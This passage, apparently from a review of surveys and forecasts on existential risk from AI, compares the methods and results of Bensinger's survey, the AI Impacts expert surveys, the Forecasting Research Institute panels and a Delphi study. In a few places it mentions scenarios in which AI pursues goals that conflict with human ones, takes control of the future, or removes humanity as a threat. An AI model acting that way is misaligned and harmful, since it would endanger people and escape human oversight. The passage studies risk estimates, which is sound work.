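If these three respondents had used their alternative second answers, and the OpenAI researcher had taken the other reading of the first question, the mean gap would have been about 8 points instead of 10, and the overall pattern would have been the same. For these individuals, though, the gap reflects how they read the questions more than their views on research and governance.

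The five people whose first answer was higher thought about the questions differently, or perhaps only more loosely. One, who answered 73% and 70%, said that some AI risks other than misalignment also have technical solutions. The MIRI respondent who answered 98% and 96% was considering the remote possibility that people deliberately save a small part of the future's value, far less than full alignment would have. The systems would then do what their deployers intended, but more research would have produced a much better outcome.

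### What the gap measures

Let A be a drastic loss that the imagined research effort would have prevented, and B a drastic loss caused by unintended AI behaviour. Some losses belong to both. Each probability is therefore the sum of a shared part and a part of its own:

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A without B)

P(B) = P(A and B) + P(B without A)

Subtracting the first line from the second removes the shared part:

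P(B) − P(A) = P(B without A) − P(A without B)

The gap is the probability of misalignment that research would not have fixed, minus the probability of other problems that research would have prevented. It equals the first probability only if the second is zero.

Two people could both answer 20% to each question, a gap of zero, and still disagree completely about what research can do for alignment. The first might think that research would prevent every catastrophe due to misalignment and no other kind. The second might think that alignment is impossible, so research would prevent none of those catastrophes, but that it would remove a separate 20% chance of disaster through war. The first person then sees a 20% chance of a drastic loss from these sources, and the second sees a 40% chance.

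One technical researcher gave a 10% probability to catastrophe from too little research and 5% to catastrophe from unintended AI behaviour. They believed that a massive research effort could also fix failures of coordination, and might help with nuclear war, climate change and resistance to authoritarianism, though they did not know what probability to give all this. Because they put the total risk from unintended AI behaviour at only 5%, at least 5 points of their 10% must come from other catastrophes. The figure is exactly 5 points if research would have prevented every catastrophe from unintended AI behaviour, and 10 if it would have prevented none of them. Subtracting the 10% from the 5% to find governance's share of the risk would give minus 5 points.

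One respondent answered 20% for A and 90% for B, the largest gap in the survey. These add up to 110%, so A and B must overlap by at least 10 points, and they can overlap by at most 20. That leaves 70 to 80 points for misalignment that the research effort would not have prevented. This respondent thought that avoiding a catastrophe takes a major effort on many fronts, and that enough technical research is "necessary but not sufficient".

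It would therefore be a mistake to attribute the 70 points to governance. Suppose that preventing those catastrophes takes both better research and a treaty. They do not count towards A, because research alone would not be enough. If Bensinger had asked a third question about too little governance, they would not have counted there either, because a treaty alone would not be enough. Most of the risk would then appear under neither question, whereas a catastrophe that either remedy could prevent on its own would count under both.

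Governance could also do a lot to prevent the losses counted in A. If research would have prevented a catastrophe, a treaty that gave researchers another twenty years might have prevented it too. Some of the risks that governance specialists worry about most are not counted in either answer. For example, a dictator who uses obedient AI systems to stay in power is not a case of unintended behaviour, and he does not count towards A if technical research would not have stopped him. Two respondents could therefore have very different fears about such a dictatorship and still give the same two numbers.

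Dividing one answer by the other does not give the proportion of misalignment risk that research could prevent. It would do so only if everything that research would prevent were also a case of misalignment, and several respondents said that they did not see it that way. The overall medians, 20% and 30%, give a ratio of two thirds. Individual ratios run from one sixth, for a person who answered 5% and 30%, to 2, for the person who answered 10% and 5%, although a proportion cannot exceed 1.

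### Bensinger's failed prediction

Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at the five organisations would answer above 10% to a question close to his first one. He tested this on the 19 respondents who named one of these organisations as their employer and worked on technical safety, governance or strategy. Eleven of them (58%) answered above 10%. Among the technical researchers, ten out of 15 (67%) did.

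He reported the miss himself. He thought views in the field had probably shifted since 2017, but said the result cast some doubt on his original claim and that he should have hedged more when repeating it. All five MIRI respondents were above 10%. Without them, six of the 14 remaining respondents (43%) were above 10%, which fits Carlsmith's impression that researchers elsewhere were less worried.

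The result depends heavily on the words "above 10%". Five of the 19 respondents answered exactly 10%, a natural round number for someone who is guessing. If the prediction had been "10% or more", 16 of the 19 (84%) would have qualified, and Bensinger would have been right. His prediction was still wrong, since he chose the threshold. But neither 58% nor 84% describes the group's level of worry well, because about a quarter of its members answered exactly 10%.

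Bensinger (2023), in *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, wrote that 91% of researchers on long-term AI topics at a list of organisations had given "double-digit probabilities" in answer to the survey's second question. This matches 40 of the 44 respondents, including those who answered exactly 10%. Of the 43 who gave a single number, 34 (79%) answered above 10%.

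The 2023 sentence also attributed the respondents' views to researchers in general. The 40 respondents were only about a third of those who received the survey. The list of organisations includes DeepMind, although no respondent named it as their employer, but omits FHI, which had more identified respondents than any other organisation. A commenter on Bensinger's 2023 post objected that citing the result without a caveat was like using a survey of philosophers of religion, most of whom believe in God, to claim that most philosophers believe in God.

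### Who answered, and how firmly

The respondents may not be typical even of the people who received the survey. Bensinger was openly pessimistic, and some recipients had probably followed the argument that led to the survey. He acknowledged that this might have anchored their answers or made them want to please him. He also checked whether his colleagues were especially likely to reply and found a modest difference at most. MIRI staff made up about 15% of recipients and 19% of the respondents who named an employer. Another 17 respondents named no employer, and including them could raise or lower the MIRI share.

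The results were higher than many readers expected. The median for unintended AI behaviour alone was 30%, three times the 10% that respondents to the survey by Clarke and colleagues gave for all kinds of AI catastrophe. Respondents from MIRI cannot fully explain the difference, because the 22 respondents who named another employer had a median of 26%.

One reader compared the results with about 15 earlier estimates, most of them by people at the same organisations, and found only about three that were higher. Bensinger suspected that pessimists are less willing to publish a number under their own name, for fear of sounding like cranks or causing a panic. That would explain why an anonymous survey came out higher than published personal estimates. The reader, still puzzled, replied that three earlier anonymous surveys had also produced lower figures. Bensinger's explanation may therefore account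 for some of the difference, but it can't account for all of it.

In the comments on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, another reader wondered whether some respondents who gave the highest answers had misread the question. They may have assumed that humanity does too little research and then estimated the chance of a drastic loss, when the survey asked for the chance that both happen and that the first causes the second. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of too little research, and an 80% chance that this would be disastrous, should answer 40%, but might have written 80%. The data cannot show whether anyone made this mistake. Another commenter replied that they expected the respondents had meant what they wrote, and that they knew at least one person in the field who held such high probabilities, though not whether that person had taken the survey.

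Many respondents had little confidence in their own numbers. One had spent about three minutes on the question. Another, who answered 10% to both questions, had not thought too hard about the difference between them, so their gap of zero is hardly a considered judgement. A CHAI researcher who answered 68% and 63% warned that a few more hours of thought or a change of mood could easily move the figures by tens of percentage points, which would be enough to reverse the five-point gap. The person who gave ranges instead of single figures felt that something "pathological" happened when they tried to answer at all. They had come to think that such probabilities help people decide which problems to work on but are unhelpful to those trying to solve this one.

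Rohin Shah (2021) called the numbers "ridiculously non-robust" in his *Alignment Newsletter* and asked readers not to link to the survey with the claim that "experts predict 30% chance of doom from AI". He had helped with the survey by commenting on its wording and suggesting that Bensinger include strategy researchers and Open Philanthropy. His warning is fair for the headline figures, but the pairs of answers are more useful, because a person who is unsure whether the risk is 20% or 50% may still have a clear reason to think that research would not remove all of it.

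Bensinger described the survey as a one-off, and nobody could now repeat it with the same groups. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists both FHI and MIRI's technical research as closed in 2024. Together they had employed 15 of the 27 respondents who said where they worked.

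## Machine-learning researchers on loss of control and other harms

Nearly everyone who answered the two 2021 surveys had chosen to work on AI risk. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI asks similar questions of people who publish research on AI and machine learning, few of whom work on safety. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it four times, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. It published the results of the fourth edition only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

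In that edition, the researchers' median probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. The figures are from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results. The median had been 5% in 2023, but the mean rose by only about two points, from 16.2%. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small proportion of respondents change their minds. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gives the same 10% median for 241 language models.

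### Who answers

AI Impacts invites everyone it can reach who has recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals to take its survey. For the fourth edition, it sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, compared with 15% in 2023. It then removed people it had invited by mistake. The organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the fourth edition, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

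Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 edition may have been biased towards an alarmist view. The estimates would be too high if worried researchers were more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace grants that safety researchers probably reply more often, but argues that there are too few of them to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, which she takes as a rough upper limit on the share of safety researchers. Respondents who had thought about the subject only a little, or very little, gave the same median of 5% as the whole group. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them.

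This is a good answer to the claim that a worried minority produced the median, but it is not a reason to trust the median as a forecast. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the report on the 2023 edition, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say they know of no unusual forecasting skill among their respondents. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in 2025.

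### Two questions about extinction

The 2022 and 2023 editions included a general question about how likely "future AI advances" were to wipe out humanity or cause its "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Both editions also included a narrower question about loss of control, which replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". A third version, new in 2023, added "within the next 100 years" to the general question.

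| Cause named in the question | Year | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The narrower question produced higher estimates in both years, even though loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause human extinction. Others include a war or an engineered virus. The probability of extinction from loss of control should therefore be no higher than the probability of extinction from AI advances in general.

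AI Impacts showed each 2023 respondent only one of the three versions, chosen at random, so no individual contradicted themselves. About half saw the general version, and about a quarter saw each of the others. Because the assignment was random, the groups should have held similar views on average, and the wording is the most likely reason for the difference.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. The standard error of a mean, which indicates how far it would typically vary from one random sample to the next, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers. For 2023, the published standard deviations give:

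general question: 23 / √1321 ≈ 0.6 points

loss of control: 26 / √661 ≈ 1.0 points

difference between the two means: √(0.6² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.2 points

The difference of 3.2 points is about 2.7 times its standard error. If the wording had no effect, a gap that large would appear in fewer than one survey in a hundred. The 2022 samples were too small to show on their own whether the wording mattered, but their gap of 4.8 points was in the same direction.

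The medians make the effect look bigger than it is. Between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents in 2023 gave a probability of 10% or more, depending on the version of the question. The highest figure must be for the loss-of-control question, the only one with a median of 10%. If a few more of its respondents had answered 5%, all three medians would have been the same. The means differ by about three points, which describes the effect more fairly than the doubling of the median from 5% to 10%.

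Portfolio reports a mean of 18.2% for the three versions of the 2024 question combined, based on 1,489 answers. That is almost the same as the mean for the general version alone, so the other two versions together must also have averaged about 18%. The loss-of-control version may still have had a higher mean, if the hundred-year version had a lower one.

### The effect of naming a cause

Psychologists have known for decades that people often judge an event to be more likely when a question names a specific way it could happen. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler gave a general account of this in 1994, which they called support theory. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If s(A) is the support for description A, and s(B) the support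 for its alternative B, then:

judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The theory departs from ordinary probability when an event has parts. Suppose A consists of two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂. Probabilities would have to add up exactly, but support only has to satisfy:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Someone asked to estimate the chance that a flight will be late may think mostly of the weather. If they are asked separately about bad weather, missing crew and technical faults, their three figures will probably add up to more than their first answer, because they knew about causes like crew shortages but did not think of them until they were asked about them.

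The inequality allows a single part to seem more likely than the whole, but does not predict it. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had already found an example in 1983. They asked one group of students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people. They asked another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that deadly. The second group gave higher estimates, even though every such flood in California is also a flood in North America.

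The two extinction questions are very similar to this. "Future AI advances" is abstract and may bring to mind better medical scans as easily as a disaster. "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" describes most of a way that extinction could happen. The hundred-year version also fits this explanation, because it narrows the general question without suggesting how extinction might happen. Its mean was lower than the general question's, as logic requires, but the gap is only 1.8 points and could be chance.

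There are at least three other explanations. Some respondents may have assumed that people lose control and estimated only what would follow, a mistake that a reader suspected in Bensinger's survey. The mistake wouldn't have to be common to explain the result. If respondents who understood the question gave 15% on average, and a tenth of the group misread it and answered 60%, the mean would be 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 60 = 19.5%, almost exactly the published figure.

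The word "disempowerment" may also have affected the answers. Both questions cover permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction, but people who cannot control the most advanced AI systems are close to disempowered by definition. Someone answering the general question may have pictured only extinction, which is harder to bring about.

Finally, the broader question may not cover everything in the narrower one. A respondent could take "AI advances" to mean technical progress itself, and blame a loss of control on careless companies or weak governments. They would then leave some losses of control out of their answer to the broader question, and their two answers would not contradict each other.

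The published results cannot separate these explanations, and several may have operated at once. The naming effect is plausible partly because other wording changes had much larger effects in the same survey. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when asked about every *occupation*, they did not give a 50% chance until 2116. The organisers don't know why, but they note that the group asked about occupations first had to consider specific ones, such as surgeon and truck driver, which might have changed their answers. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some rare events.

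Researchers could help distinguish between these explanations by giving a third group the general question with its parts spelled out ("through loss of control, war, misuse or anything else"). Support theory predicts that this wording would raise the answers. If people had instead misread the loss-of-control question, the new wording would have no effect. Researchers could also ask the same people both original questions, since many would notice if their second answer was inconsistent with their first.

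Until someone does this, these figures cannot show what share of AI risk comes from loss of control. Dividing the 2023 means (19.4 by 16.2) gives a share of 120%, which is impossible even before counting the risk from war and misuse.

Naming a cause can also distort a survey whose answers must add up to 100%. The listed scenarios gain support because they are described, while everything under "other" remains as vague as "future AI advances". In the survey by Clarke and colleagues, "other" still received a larger share than any named scenario. If the naming effect applies to safety researchers too, a longer list would probably have reduced the five scenarios' share even further.

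Answers to another question in the 2023 edition suggest how much the format matters. Respondents had to assume that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% between possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the extremely bad outcome was 9%, against 16.2% for the general extinction question. Nearly everyone answered both this question and one of the three about extinction, so different samples cannot explain the gap. If anything, the 9% should have been the higher figure, because it assumes that very capable AI exists and could include terrible outcomes in which humanity survives. Support theory offers an explanation, because describing the good and middling outcomes adds support to those alternatives. Question order may also have played a part, since the extinction questions came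 at the end of the survey.

### Ratings of concern

A separate set of questions in the survey covers eleven scenarios, ranging from biased AI systems that worsen injustice to AI with badly chosen goals. In 2023, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, ranked first, with 86% calling it a "substantial" or "extreme" concern. It was followed by large-scale manipulation of public opinion (79%), dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%), authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (73%) and worsening economic inequality (71%).

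The order was similar in 2024. Portfolio reports that 83% of respondents had this level of concern about false information and 77% about manipulation. The shares for dangerous groups, authoritarian control and inequality were all between 69% and 72%. Only 46% had the same level of concern about a powerful AI with badly set goals, and 43% about an AI that causes a catastrophe.

These figures don't show that the researchers see misinformation as a bigger danger than misaligned AI, and they don't justify giving it a larger share of the risk. The 83% is the proportion of people who ticked one of two boxes, not a probability. The percentages also don't have to add up to 100%, because a respondent can be very worried about all eleven scenarios, and the top five figures for 2023 alone add up to 382%.

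Concern also mixes how likely something is with how bad it would be, as Grace and colleagues point out, and the answers don't separate the two. Suppose a respondent is 95% sure that AI will spread a great deal of false information in the next thirty years, but sees only a one-in-a-thousand chance that this would lead to an existential catastrophe. The respondent also gives a 5% probability to AI systems taking control, which would certainly be an existential catastrophe. They could reasonably call false information an extreme concern and a takeover a substantial one. Yet the probability of an existential catastrophe would be 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.1%, from false information and 5% from a takeover. If asked to assume that one of the two had caused a catastrophe and to divide 100% between them, the respondent would give false information about 2%.

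Dividing each concern rating by the sum of the ratings would not solve this problem. The shares would add up to 100%, but false information would still get nearly twice the share of badly set goals. Many of the scenarios are also not catastrophes in themselves, and they overlap. For example, an authoritarian ruler might well use false information to stay in power.

Between 2023 and 2024, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment doubled, while concern about the top two scenarios fell by two or three points. Those falls may be noise, but concern did not rise along with the median probability.

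Other surveys show a similar mismatch. Portfolio cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended response. A person can put that risk at 10% and, without contradiction, worry more about something already happening. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that even among specialists, "overreliance and unsafe use" ranked eighth of 24 risks as a top concern but twentieth by severity.

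Ratings of concern are more useful as a rough guide to which problems researchers want addressed. The survey also asked about this more directly, and in 2024, 72% of respondents thought society should give AI safety research more or much more priority. In the 2023 edition, 54% called the alignment problem very important or among the most important problems in their field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but most did not consider it more valuable to work on today. The 2023 questionnaire defined "AI safety research" broadly enough to include policy research and work on making AI systems easier to interpret, so a respondent who wanted more of it could have meant either governance or technical work.

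## How forecasters divide AI risk by type of harm

AI Impacts asks about permanent and severe disempowerment, but there is no agreed test for it, so nobody could mark most answers right or wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score forecasts, asks about deaths, money and official classifications, with a threshold and a date for each. Its questions divide the risk by the harm done, regardless of what kind of failure caused it.

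The Forecasting Research Institute's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers a new set of questions in each wave. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the panel with 339 experts. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitics) and about 1,400 members of the public, weighted to resemble the US population. The ninth wave, on major risks, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results.

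### Harm events, crime and authoritarian rule

The lowest threshold was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% probability, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. They most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

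The threshold for a global catastrophe was far higher. More than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period had to die by the end of it, which would be over 800 million deaths with today's population. The panel gave separate forecasts for two levels of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's forecasts for an AI catastrophe and for the losses from cyber-enabled crime that people report to the FBI.

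| Outcome | Date | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe | by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe | by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Reported cybercrime losses | 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Reported cybercrime losses | 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Reported cybercrime losses | 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

For authoritarian rule, the panel forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index would class as authoritarian in 2040. Two are classed that way now, China and Russia. Without any assumption about AI, the median expert and the median superforecaster expected the number to stay about the same. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance of four or more and a 5% chance of five or more.

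### The risk that faster progress adds

Subtracting the forecast for the slow scenario from the forecast for the rapid one gives an estimate of the risk that faster progress adds:

added risk by 2100 = P(catastrophe | rapid) − P(catastrophe | slow) = 10% − 2% = 8 percentage points

The forecast is five times as high in the rapid scenario for both 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. Optimists and pessimists gave much the same reason in their written comments, which was that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

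This is only a rough measure of the effect of speed itself, and the institute acknowledges that the scenarios "partially" identify the added risk. A world in which AI advances rapidly probably differs from a slow one in other ways too. It may have a fiercer race between states, for instance, which would itself be dangerous. The cybercrime forecasts already differ by $6 billion for 2026, even though the scenarios describe AI in 2030 and 2026 was nearly half over when the survey took place.

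The slow scenario also includes further AI progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) argued that the slowest scenario in an earlier wave already described something close to artificial general intelligence. If the same is true of the ninth wave, the 8 points leave out much of the risk that AI adds compared with a world where its progress stalls.

To combine the two forecasts into one overall probability, you would need to know how likely each scenario is. The panel's early waves asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best description of what had happened, so the answers were not probabilities of the scenarios, though they looked like them. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, and would then answer 20% for "rapid" while thinking its probability is zero.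 According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the LEAP team corrected its wording but maintained that the major findings stood.

The panel also estimated the probability of a global catastrophe from any cause. If progress is rapid, the median expert put this at 15% by 2100, against 10% for an AI catastrophe. The institute divided each person's estimate for an AI catastrophe by their estimate for any catastrophe. The median share was about 67% in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. These shares compare AI with other causes of catastrophe and don't show how much of the AI risk experts attribute to misuse or misalignment, whereas the survey by Clarke and colleagues compared kinds of AI catastrophe with each other.

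Rapid progress could carry a higher risk of catastrophe without being worse overall. The institute reported the next wave in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow.

### The 2022 tournament

The institute had already separated AI from other dangers in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants forecast alone, then in teams, and wrote down their reasons. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to pay a prize, so the institute also asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and rewarded those who came closest.

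Catastrophe had the same definition as in LEAP, and extinction meant a world population below 5,000. The medians for 2100 below come from the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and from posts the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar on AI and with Bridget Williams on biological risk.

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
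|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered and natural pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% | 1.01% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters attributed 0.8 percentage points of their 1.8% probability of catastrophe, and nearly all of their 0.012% probability of extinction, to engineered pathogens. They put the probability of extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids, at 0.0043%.

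Superforecasters thought nuclear war was nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, which here means killing almost everyone. AI makes up 27% of the sum of their median estimates for AI, nuclear war and pathogens for catastrophe, and about 82% for extinction. The same people answered both questions about the same century, so the difference comes from the threshold alone. A nuclear war could easily kill a billion people and leave many more alive, whereas some forecasters argued that an AI system might deliberately remove humanity as a threat.

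The rows are not shares of a total. The superforecasters' median extinction risks for the separate causes add up to less than half of the 1% they gave for any cause in a separate question. In the last column, AI experts gave the figures for AI, and only seven biological-risk experts gave those for pathogens. The organisers asked about pathogens in a survey after the tournament, without discussion or written reasons, because they feared that teams might produce dangerous information.

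Participants' funding choices depended on more than how probable they thought each danger was. In surveys before and after the tournament, both groups gave AI the largest share of an additional $10,000 and of 100 new researchers. But in the later survey, when superforecasters divided $50 billion in a world with no existing spending, they gave the most to nuclear risk. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin, even if nuclear risk deserved more in total.

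### Why experts and superforecasters disagreed

The median AI expert's estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the median superforecaster's. Months of argument changed few minds, even among the most active participants.

Different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive explain only part of the gap between superforecasters and experts. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high. The comparison is imperfect because the second question did not require that AI cause the extinction.

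The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people from the two sides. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* defines an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group put the risk of one from AI at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. For the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%. The ratio between the groups' estimates fell from more than 160 to 32, so part of their disagreement was about whether humanity would recover.

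By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the probability of this happening by then at 2.3%, and experts at 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%.

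This is only a weak reason to trust the experts' figures for extinction. Both groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, short-run accuracy barely correlated with views on long-term risk. Someone can underestimate how quickly AI will improve at mathematics and still be right that it won't cause human extinction.

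The institute's scoring method seemed to favour the sceptics, because people who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower probabilities of extinction. However, the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another's answers, and they are a small group who had often discussed forecasts together. Recruitment may also have affected the results, since a reader of the announcement pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Another reader noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusual.

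### A pandemic designed with AI help

Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI system to design a pathogen, releases it and kills a tenth of humanity. The tournament's questions, as worded, classify this under biology because the pathogen is genetically engineered and the group would count as a "non-state actor" in the questions on bioweapons.

It could also belong under AI. The tournament asked whether artificial intelligence "will cause" extinction, and the AI system is a cause if the group could not have made the pathogen without it. At least one team read the question this broadly. Hadshar reports that it attributed some of the risk to the use of AI in areas that were already dangerous, such as pathogens. Other participants wrote about a pathogen that an AI system develops or releases itself. That is a clearer case of AI catastrophe, but Williams notes that it might fall outside the bioweapons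 questions, since an AI system may not count as a non-state actor.

The choice matters a good deal for the split. Superforecasters gave a catastrophe from AI 2.13% and one from engineered pathogens 0.8%. Suppose that AI designs the pathogen in half of the second group, or 0.4 points, and that forecasters originally counted all of these under biology:

| Rule | AI | Engineered pathogens | AI's share of the two |
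|---|---|---|---|
| Count by weapon | 2.13% | 0.8% | 73% |
| Count by use of AI | 2.53% | 0.4% | 86% |

The total risk is 2.93% either way. If forecasters counted these pandemics under both headings, the two figures would add up to 3.33%, which is 0.4 points too high. The rule hardly affects the superforecasters' extinction figures, because moving their entire 0.01% for engineered pathogens to AI would only raise the AI figure from 0.38% to 0.39%.

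A later study by the institute suggests that half may be too low, at least for smaller epidemics. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology forecast the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median forecast was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain benchmarks, such as matching expert teams on a virology problem-solving test. In that case, AI would account for 1.2 of the 1.5 percentage points, or 80% of the risk. But because humans cause all of these epidemics, a survey that classified risk by who was responsible could attribute none of it to AI.

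LEAP has the same difficulty. The institute describes its catastrophe as "directly caused by AI" in one place and "AI-related" in another, and the terrorist group's pandemic fits the second description much better. Panellists who gave AI a large share of catastrophic risk argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Those who gave it a small share treated the other routes as substantial, separate risks. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about how to classify the same events.

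### Checking the forecasts

The safety researchers' splits assume that a catastrophe has already happened, so no earlier event can confirm or refute them. Some LEAP forecasts, including those on cybercrime, can be checked within a few years, but only for the pace of progress that actually occurs. If progress is rapid, the FBI's figures can show whether $70 billion was a good forecast for 2031. The added risk will remain an estimate, because nobody will learn what losses would have been if progress had been slow.

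Forecasts need strict rules if they are to be checked, and those rules can exclude events close to what people had in mind. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count because both models had already been released.

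The thresholds also exclude catastrophes in which people survive, so if AI systems took control of the future without killing anyone, this would count as neither a catastrophe nor an extinction in the tournament. LEAP's question on authoritarian rule covers a different loss of freedom, and only up to 2040. A government that became authoritarian for reasons unrelated to AI would count, regardless of whether the change was permanent.

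The forecasts do not separate misalignment from misuse. A cyberattack that did $100 billion of damage would count as an AI-driven harm event whether criminals told an AI system to launch it or the system did so against its developers' wishes.

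## The 2026 Delphi study of 24 AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026 by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, reports a late-2025 survey of 272 specialists on how much harm each of 24 AI risks would do over the next five years. Unlike the Forecasting Research Institute, the researchers asked about misuse and misalignment separately. One of the 24 risks is AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, and another is people using AI for cyberattacks and weapons. Panellists rated each risk separately, so their answers did not have to add up to 100%. They also estimated each risk again, assuming a reasonable effort to reduce it, which gives some idea of what they think such an effort could achieve.

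### Three rounds of answers

In a Delphi study, a panel answers the same questions anonymously over several rounds, and the members see one another's answers between rounds. Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with a well-known colleague. The method should resolve disagreements caused by misreading a question and leave the real ones in place.

In September 2025, panellists gave their first ratings and, if they wished, their reasons. In October, the researchers showed them charts of everyone's ratings and the comments, all anonymous, and let them revise their answers. They repeated this in November. The researchers filled in each person's earlier answers in advance, which saved time but also made it easy to keep them unchanged. One panellist changed their scores for competitive dynamics because, after reading the comments, they decided that many severe catastrophes would start with developers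 cutting corners on safety.

The researchers recruited panellists by emailing conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, and by asking participants to suggest colleagues. They sent 826 invitations in these two ways, and 163 people (20%) completed the survey. The other panellists came through other professional networks or volunteered through a public form. All panellists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Of the 272 panellists, 214 completed all three rounds.

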